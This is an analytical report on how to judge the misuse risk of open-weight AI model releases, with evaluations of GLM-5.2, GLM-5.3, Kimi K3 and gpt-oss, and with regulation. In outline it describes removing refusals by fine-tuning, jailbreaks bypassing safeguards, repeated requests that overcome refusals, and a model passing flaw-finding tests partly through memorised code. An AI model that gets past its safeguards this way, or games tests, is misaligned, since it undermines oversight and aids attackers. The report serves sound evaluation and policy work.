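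Jailbreaks are a particularly hard alternative to assess. Wallace and colleagues used a no-refusal version of o3 to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into harmless requests. They describe this as an upper bound. A real attacker also has to get past filters and will often get less.

Using an upper bound for what an attacker can do with the new model is cautious, but using one for what they could do without it can understate the risk the model adds. Suppose novices have a 0.30% chance of success with the new model and a 0.20% chance with real jailbreaks of the closed model, but would have a 0.28% chance if the closed model never refused. A developer that used 0.28% as the baseline would calculate that its new model adds 0.2 successes per 1,000 attempts, when it really adds one.

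### OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models

OpenAI made the opposite error by maliciously fine-tuning gpt-oss but not the open-weight models it compared it with. If $A$ is gpt-oss, $B$ is a rival, and a star marks a version after malicious fine-tuning, the comparison measured

$$h(A^{*}) - h(B) = \bigl[h(A^{*}) - h(B^{*})\bigr] + \bigl[h(B^{*}) - h(B)\bigr]$$

The first bracket on the right is what gpt-oss adds for an attacker who could fine-tune either model. The second is what the rival would gain from fine-tuning, which nobody measured. That gain can't be negative for an attacker who keeps the better version, so the comparison tends to overstate what gpt-oss adds. If fine-tuning had raised the score of DeepSeek's model by about 3 to 5 points, gpt-oss would have had no lead on SecureBio's tests.

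Wallace and colleagues did make some fairer comparisons. They tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently based on a DeepSeek model, to see how much a browser might help a rival model. They also compared the released gpt-oss without browsing to the other released models. On most biology tests, at least one of those models scored about as well as gpt-oss or better.

This criticism therefore doesn't undermine OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already do, at least compared with other open-weight models. But the comparison is a poor guide to how much governments and companies need to prepare, because it understates the danger from models that attackers already have.

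Another developer could easily underestimate how dangerous its own model is compared with a rival if it tests its own model as released but tests the rival after someone has fine-tuned it and connected it to good tools. To avoid this, testers should spend the same effort on every model they compare.

### How far open-weight models are behind

An assessor also has to keep the baseline up to date, because new open-weight models appear every few months. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had put the lag at three months and about 7 points.

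These averages hide a lot of uncertainty about individual models. According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But the uncertainty range around each score is more than 10 points wide, and the two ranges mostly overlap.

UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind leading closed models in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched leading closed models from February on short tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it matched only one from the previous November. UK AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

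The lag could grow again. UK AISI warns that its result doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the large improvements in two closed models from April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model performed significantly below the most recent leading models in a joint British and American evaluation in July.

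Open-weight models usually lag slightly behind the closed frontier, which makes that frontier a poor baseline for judging open-weight releases. Almost every release would pass the comparison, even as the absolute danger kept rising. The lag is also measured using models as their developers supply them. An attacker can use the full capabilities of an altered open-weight model but only what jailbreaks allow from a closed one, so the open-weight model may already be the better tool for some attackers.

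A short lag can also reduce the marginal risk of a release, because a similar model might soon appear anyway. If the release adds two successful attacks a year, but another developer would publish an equally capable model four months later, the release adds only about 0.7 in total. This argument requires good evidence that the other developer would publish. It also fails if the first release helps the other developer catch up, or if each developer uses the other's plans as an excuse.

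The lag gives defenders some warning. UK AISI treats it as time for organisations with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers have similar capabilities without the safeguards. Assessors can also use tests of today's closed models to estimate the baseline several months from now.

### How small increases add up

If every developer compares its model only with the latest alternative, a series of individually acceptable releases can create an unacceptable total risk. Suppose developers release any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by less than 0.05 percentage points. They would reject a model that raises it from 0.1% to 0.3% in one step, but accept ten successive models that each raise it by 0.02 percentage points and together produce the same increase.

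| Releases so far | Chance of success | Added by the latest release, per 1,000 attempts | Added since the start, per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | – | – |
| 1 | 0.12% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.20% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.30% | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The numbers above are invented, but the general abilities of open-weight models have also risen in fairly small steps. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 in July 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. Each step is smaller than the uncertainty around the scores. The index doesn't measure dangerous abilities, but if those rise in the same way, tests that compare each release with the previous one may keep finding no clear difference.

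The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recognises this problem and asks developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. One way to do this is to keep an old baseline, such as the web alone or the open-weight models available on a fixed date, and report the total increase over that baseline alongside the increase from the latest release.

An absolute limit sets a level of risk that no release may exceed, however little the release adds. In the example, a limit of two expected successes per 1,000 attempts would allow the first five releases and stop the sixth. The limit can differ between open-weight and closed models. According to the framework, open-weight models should reach a danger threshold at a lower level of capability, since more people can modify them and nobody can control their use.

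The main objection to an absolute limit is that when several models above it are already public, keeping back another equally capable one prevents little harm and denies people its benefits. If only one developer obeys the limit, it may lose users to others that don't.

This is a good argument against relying only on absolute limits, but not against measuring absolute risk. A developer needs to know the marginal risk to judge whether its own decision matters, while governments and potential victims need to know the absolute risk to decide how much to spend on protection. An absolute limit also works better if the main developers adopt it before any of them has crossed it, because then no developer can point to a more dangerous model that is already public.

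Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because it would have few ways to intervene after release. But because the release can't be undone, absolute risk matters too. A model that adds little risk today may later contribute to a total that nobody would have approved.

The right absolute limit depends partly on how well society can cope with attacks. The framework takes this into account, so a capability might be tolerable where companies screen DNA orders and fix software quickly but intolerable elsewhere. People anywhere can download an open-weight model, which suggests basing its limit on less well-prepared places.

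### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The calculation so far leaves out people who use a model to prevent harm. In July 2026 a large group of companies argued in an open letter that these benefits are a reason not to prohibit open weights. Microsoft led the effort, and 235 companies had signed by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined after the first signatories and that Anthropic hadn't signed.

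The letter, published by Microsoft (2026), argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers to detect, simulate and respond to new threats. With open weights, many separate teams can examine a model and fix vulnerabilities. It also argues that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

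Hugging Face's use of open-weight models to investigate the attack by OpenAI agents illustrates the first argument. Organisations that can't send confidential data to an outside provider may also need open-weight models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days in a post for the company. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen some kinds of competition and give customers more control. But he rejected the claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests, since many of the signatories sell the chips and cloud services that open-weight models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

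The formula shows how much help defenders would need. Suppose a release would raise attackers' chance of success from $s$ to $s'$ if nobody improved their defences, and that defenders use the same model to stop a share $f$ of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The release leaves total harm unchanged when

$$f = 1 - \frac{s}{s'}$$

If the chance would otherwise rise to 0.3%, defenders have to stop two-thirds of those attacks to keep it at 0.1%, but only one in six to keep it at 0.25%.

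Only the defence that the release makes possible should count, just as only the added harm counts as marginal risk. Many defenders can already use closed models, which are generally several months ahead of open-weight ones, so another open-weight model may add little for them. It adds more for people who can't afford or use closed models, or whose work those models misclassify as an attack.

Risk also depends on how quickly defenders can fix flaws. A company that uses a model to find flaws in its software before release can remove them for every customer at once. After release, the company has to write a fix and wait for customers to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine that still has the flaw. The same model could therefore help defenders more with software still in development and attackers more with old equipment that people rarely update.

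In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) discusses a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He interprets it to mean that the agencies no longer believe governments can restrict powerful offensive AI to people with good intentions, and he agrees. If they are right, one more release at the same level adds little risk, but organisations have to strengthen their defences whatever the developer decides. A much more capable release could still add substantial risk.

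The argument that releasing a model helps defenders is weaker in biology. A software company can send out a fix within hours, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer, and a model can speed up only part of that work. The letter's argument about matching attackers' capabilities explicitly concerns cybersecurity, so an assessor shouldn't use it to offset a biological risk without separate evidence that the release would improve biological defences.

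## What developers, evaluators and regulators do

Much of the public evidence about recent open-weight models comes from people outside the companies that develop them. When Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported scores for coding but none for hacking or the strength of the model's safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST.

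A developer may have run a test without publishing the result. In August Z.AI did publish hacking scores for GLM-5.2, as a comparison for its successor, GLM-5.3. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reproduces them from the new model's documentation. Z.AI must have tested the older model, though perhaps only after releasing it. When a developer has published no result, an assessor should record it as unpublished and ask whether the developer ran the test.

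### Government tests

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers under its own control, so no provider's filters or hidden instructions could affect the results. It also reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores to check that it had set up the model properly. Small details of the setup can change scores. On mathematics tests, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.AI had supplied.

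CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. One of its tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and measures how far it gets towards taking control. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

CAISI did not test the worst case, because it left every model's trained refusals in place, including GLM-5.2's, although it used versions of the closed models without their outer filters. This probably made little difference for hacking, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks on which CAISI counted refusals. It matters more for biology, where CAISI asked the model sensitive questions to see whether it complied and how much detail it gave. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so the biology test measured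 refusals but not dangerous knowledge.

To examine the effect of the token budget, UK AISI tested the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also tested them on a larger set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each. They matched the same closed models on both sets, so a small budget can be enough to rank models even when it understates what each can do. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, mostly when asked to work out how a program functions without its source code, but the testers overcame this by repeating the request a few times.

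The two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. NIST published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. An assessment is most useful before the weights are released, while the developer can still change its plans. Because of how the model was hosted, the institutes could run just some hacking tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

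Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's report had given GLM-5.2 21%, so a gap of a few points between two evaluations means little. Kimi K3 didn't gain full control through any of the 41 flaws, whereas the best closed models did so through 20 on average. On "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps but completed one of its ten runs. A patient attacker would care more about that one success than about the average. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

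In earlier work, from 2025, CAISI compared three Chinese models from DeepSeek with four American ones, including gpt-oss. The best American model solved 20–80% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack an agent by planting malicious instructions in material the agent reads. Hijacking matters to a company that runs such an agent, but it is a different danger from misuse by someone who holds the weights.

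### What a test through an API can show

SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology in 2026 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

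SaferAI used GLM-5.2 through a public API and did not run the weights itself. Someone who holds the same weights can normally get at least the same performance from them, so the capability results are a valid lower bound for the downloadable model. The lack of refusals probably also carries over, because the model alone is unlikely to stop a request that neither its training nor the provider's filters stopped.

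However, an API test can't show what the model would do after someone removed its refusals or trained it further. The tester also can't be sure which model is answering, since a provider may serve a compressed copy, add its own instructions or change the model without notice. CAISI warns that tests run through such services could give different results from its own, especially on safeguards. If GLM-5.2 had refused some tasks, SaferAI couldn't easily have told whether the refusals came from the weights or from a filter that a downloader wouldn't have.

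The comparison with Claude is also limited. Claude's safeguards held up against SaferAI's requests, but Claude got no capability score because it refused to take the test. The result therefore doesn't show what a thief could do with Claude's weights.

SaferAI's and CAISI's findings probably differ because of how the requests were worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 harmful hacking requests, each of which clearly stated a malicious purpose. As with SaferAI, it didn't refuse when CAISI set technical tasks without one, so refusals of this kind stop only attackers who state their malicious purpose.

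### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August, when they appeared on Hugging Face. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed more testing and stronger controls before release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, only selected security partners had access.

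Z.AI describes the model's hacking ability as "emergent" in its documentation and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true, because practice at finding flaws may have improved the model's ability to exploit them more than Z.AI expected. In scores reproduced by KIberblick, GLM-5.3 improved less on its predecessor at finding flaws (from 77.2 to 84.5) than at exploiting them (from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench). On another exploitation test, Z.AI reported a score of 105 with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit.

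Baptista and Chen report that the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the model gets the trained refusals but not the screening and monitoring systems.

Later tests suggest that these refusals were weak. The security company Irregular ran the released version through 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The closed model GPT-6 Astra did much better, completing nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled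 tests, researchers say*. The same article reports that NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so its findings should be checked against other sources, and Irregular's results provide some confirmation. The bypass rate matters mainly for people who use the model as released. For attackers who can alter it, it matters more that Anthropic weakened the refusals in a copy of the weights and the copy could still do most of its normal tasks, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back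 in focus*.

On ExploitBench, Anthropic got complete exploits from GLM-5.3 in 50 of 410 attempts and from Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3's 12% success rate is far below the score of 54.4 that Z.AI reported on the same benchmark. Z.AI probably counted partial progress, as CAISI does, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits, so comparing the two figures directly would mislead an assessor.

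Some of GLM-5.3's ability may also come from memory. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can spot the change. This would help much less with a real flaw, which is usually part of the code the model memorized. Cutting off internet access doesn't solve this problem, as Help Net Security notes, so testers need private code or flaws newer than the training data.

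The two-week delay could help defenders only if they used it to fix vulnerabilities. Z.AI says that a campaign on real software identified 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. Two weeks is very little time to confirm that many flaws, repair them and get users to install the updates. Anthropic, by comparison, limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April 2026, and they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by late September.

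The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, presents the release as an example of good practice. It says the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. It cites Z.AI's statement of 14 August, two weeks before the weights were released, which is better evidence of the plan than of what happened. A Concordia AI researcher told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He may well be right, and the delay is a useful precedent, but he works for Z.AI's partner on the framework.

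Another control is Z.AI's licence, which requires some large hosting companies to undergo a security review by Z.AI, according to IlSoftware.it. The requirement may influence law-abiding businesses, but an attacker who has already downloaded the weights can ignore it.

### Which versions the tests covered

The table compares OpenAI's study of gpt-oss with the outside tests of newer models.

| Model | Evaluator | Version tested | Tests and limits |
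|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, with METR reviewing the method | Refusals removed, with further training in biology and hacking | Written biology questions with a browser, and hacking challenges with 12 attempts each |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Unaltered weights | Exploit-building with up to 300 messages per flaw |
| GLM-5.2 | SaferAI | Unaltered, through an API | Hacking and biology tasks |
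| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Unaltered | Short hacking tasks, and simulated networks with up to 100 million tokens a run |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Unaltered | Exploit-building, and a simulated network with up to 100 million tokens a run |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | Unaltered weights | 13 simulated attacks with several stages |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Unaltered, and with weakened refusals | Exploit-building, and searches for flaws alongside human researchers |

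Evaluators now commonly test open-weight models with tools, and some allow very long runs. They alter the models much less often. Of the evaluators in the table, only OpenAI trained a model further in a dangerous subject. Evaluators also cover biology less well than hacking.

In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute said that testing what a model can do after hostile further training is a crucial step for open-weight releases. Its public comparison of open-weight and closed models in July 2026 reported no such tests, but the comparison was meant to measure how far open-weight models lag behind, not to decide whether they should be released. The institute may also have done more testing in private.

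### From test results to a release decision

Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework asks developers to weigh four dimensions when they decide how much capability is too much:

- **Deployment environment** covers where people run the model, under what rules and with what oversight.
- **Threat source** covers who or what could cause harm, including malicious users, human error and faults in the model.
- **Enabling capability** is what a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights after further training.
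- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

We can write the exposure created by a release as $X(e,t,c)$, where $e$, $t$ and $c$ stand for the environment, the threat sources and the capability. If $r$ is the exposure that society can absorb, the model crosses the threshold when

$$X(e,t,c) > r$$

Publishing the weights makes the environment more permissive and adds threat sources, which raises $X$ at every level of capability. The model therefore reaches the limit $r$ at a lower capability $c$ than it would behind an API, so the framework sets lower capability thresholds for open-weight models.

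The framework provides no scale for any of these quantities and relies on holistic judgement. This is understandable, since nobody knows how to measure resilience to a biological attack in the same units as a benchmark score. But two developers could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence, and an outsider couldn't show that either had broken the rule. METR had the same problem with OpenAI's holistic process for gpt-oss.

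The result of the judgement places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered versions | Publishes the weights with documentation and follows their effects |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with measures by the developer and hosting sites | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or offers an API while it evaluates publication |
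| Red | The model crosses a red line, meaning an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

The condition for the green zone is strict because it covers versions of the model without refusals and versions that someone has maliciously trained, so a model that is safe only because it refuses harmful requests doesn't qualify.

The yellow zone is harder to apply. Controls such as approved access work only while the developer still holds the weights, so they stop working once a staged release ends in publication. A two-week wait isn't enough by itself to make a yellow model green before then. Tests would have to show, for example, that the model is less dangerous than the developer feared, or defenders would have to fix enough flaws to raise $r$.

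Also under the framework, a developer may no longer rely on its earlier tests after any material change in the model's training data, post-training, design, ability to use tools and act as an agent, or method of release. The developer should then re-test the affected parts.

GLM-5.3 shows why this is sensible. It kept the base of GLM-5.2 and changed mainly the later training, according to IlSoftware.it, yet its ExploitBench score more than doubled. Anyone relying on tests of the older model would have greatly underestimated the newer one's score. OpenAI found that specialised training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but GLM-5.3's improvement makes that finding less reassuring. Most attackers lack a developer's resources and could not repeat Z.AI's training, which covered much more than hacking, but the best-resourced ones might.

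These triggers cover changes the developer makes. After publication, other people improve the tools, and the developer may not know. A developer could extend the rule by re-testing its published models whenever a new scaffold substantially raises the scores of similar models. If the results were bad, it couldn't recall the weights, but it could warn defenders and take the results into account in its next release.

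### What governments ask for

Governments have so far mostly required companies to be open about how they manage weapons and hacking risks, without prescribing particular technical measures, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Companies set their own capability thresholds, and nearly all published safety frameworks include thresholds for chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

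The main U.S. guidance on misuse is NIST AI 800-1, a voluntary draft published in January 2025 by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Its seven objectives are to identify the risk, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before deployment, respond to misuse and disclose what the developer has done. The draft covers models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities, so a developer who follows it must consider altered versions even if the released model refuses harmful requests.

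Two of these objectives change when a developer publishes the weights. Preventing theft no longer matters, and the developer can't monitor misuse alone. The draft therefore suggests roles for other organisations, such as hosting sites that could watch for misuse and report it. It also asks testers to compensate for having fewer resources than an attacker when they elicit a model's capabilities, and warns that others may build a model into unexpected systems.

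The draft was a second version for public comment, and it drew part of its authority from an executive order by President Biden. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that President Trump rescinded that order in the same month, and it found no enforceable federal rules specifically for open-weight models as of July 2025.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones if a model poses what it calls systemic risk. The Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must comply with the Act in another way. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

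Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from the rules on systemic risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists the main requirements as model evaluations, adversarial testing, reports of serious incidents and cybersecurity. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories should also elicit as much capability from a model as realistic misusers could, including through tools, scaffolds, more computation and further training. For an open-weight model, this comes close to the worst-case test that OpenAI ran, though a developer can still dispute which attackers are realistic.

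Someone who modifies a published model can take on a developer's duties if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This could apply to a company that retrains a model extensively. Whether it applies to a hobbyist who removes refusals is less clear, although removing them takes very little work and may increase the danger considerably. Regulators would in any case find it hard to enforce these duties against an anonymous uploader outside Europe.

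*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades nine developers against the Code's systemic risks. Its scores include 73.5 for Anthropic, 59.3 for Z.AI, 33.9 for Meta, 31.6 for DeepSeek and 17.9 for Mistral. Several of the benchmarks behind these grades record whether a model helps with harmful requests. Such refusal scores are an easy way to check compliance, but relying on them makes the grades much less informative about open-weight models than about closed products.

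### Who judges the developers, and who pays

The most common criticism of these arrangements is that developers judge themselves. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent with minimal evaluation. They also argue that outsiders can't verify whether a company follows its own framework. Their example is Meta, which had recently released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its framework, which did not commit it to publishing one.

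Unpublished thresholds, such as OpenAI's for gpt-oss, make this worse. Developers can also compare a model with existing ones instead of using a fixed limit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's chemical-weapons risk as "Limited". It cites the developer's tests and an outside evaluation, and argues that Beam knows about as much chemistry as other open-weight models. The conclusion may be right, and the outside evaluation supports it. But the report relies partly on the wide availability of similar models, and by that reasoning each release makes the next one easier to justify.

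Supporters of open weights can point out that publication lets anybody check a developer's claims, and outsiders did learn a lot from testing GLM-5.3. But CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights appeared and Anthropic published its own after 32 days, whereas altered copies of popular models usually appear within three days. Outside tests after publication help people defending against misuse and inform the next release, but they come too late to affect the decision to release the weights. Evaluators can publish results before the weights come out, as they did in the joint test of Kimi K3.

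A more serious objection is that strict testing would burden small developers and open research. The tests need specialists in biological weapons, who are scarce, and much of what they know is secret. Researchers need published weights to study how models work internally, and small groups adapt the models to languages that large companies neglect. If every group had to pay for a full misuse assessment, many would give up, and the largest companies would face less competition.

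There is good reason to limit the strictest requirements to models that could plausibly be dangerous. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight language models were about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule for all of them would make little sense. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework applies only to models near the frontier. It calls for the most thorough tests, including an outside audit, when an open-weight model would exceed the best closed models, and for simplified tests when it is well below them. Because the frontier keeps advancing, a fixed list of dangerous abilities would be a safer guide than the frontier to which models need full testing.

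Some of the tests are also cheap. At the developer's advertised prices, UK AISI's ten runs of GLM-5.2 on "The Last Ones" cost about $460 in total. Removing refusals before testing costs little. Building a realistic simulation takes far more money and expertise, but a public institute can build one and let many developers use it. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford a million dollars of domain-specific training, but a small laboratory cannot. A group that only adapts a published model could rely on the original assessment and test what its own changes affect.

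The cost of testing does not justify keeping thresholds secret. A developer can say what result would stop a release without revealing the test questions or any hazardous detail. If even the threshold is too sensitive to publish, an outside evaluator can see it in confidence and state publicly whether the model stayed below it.
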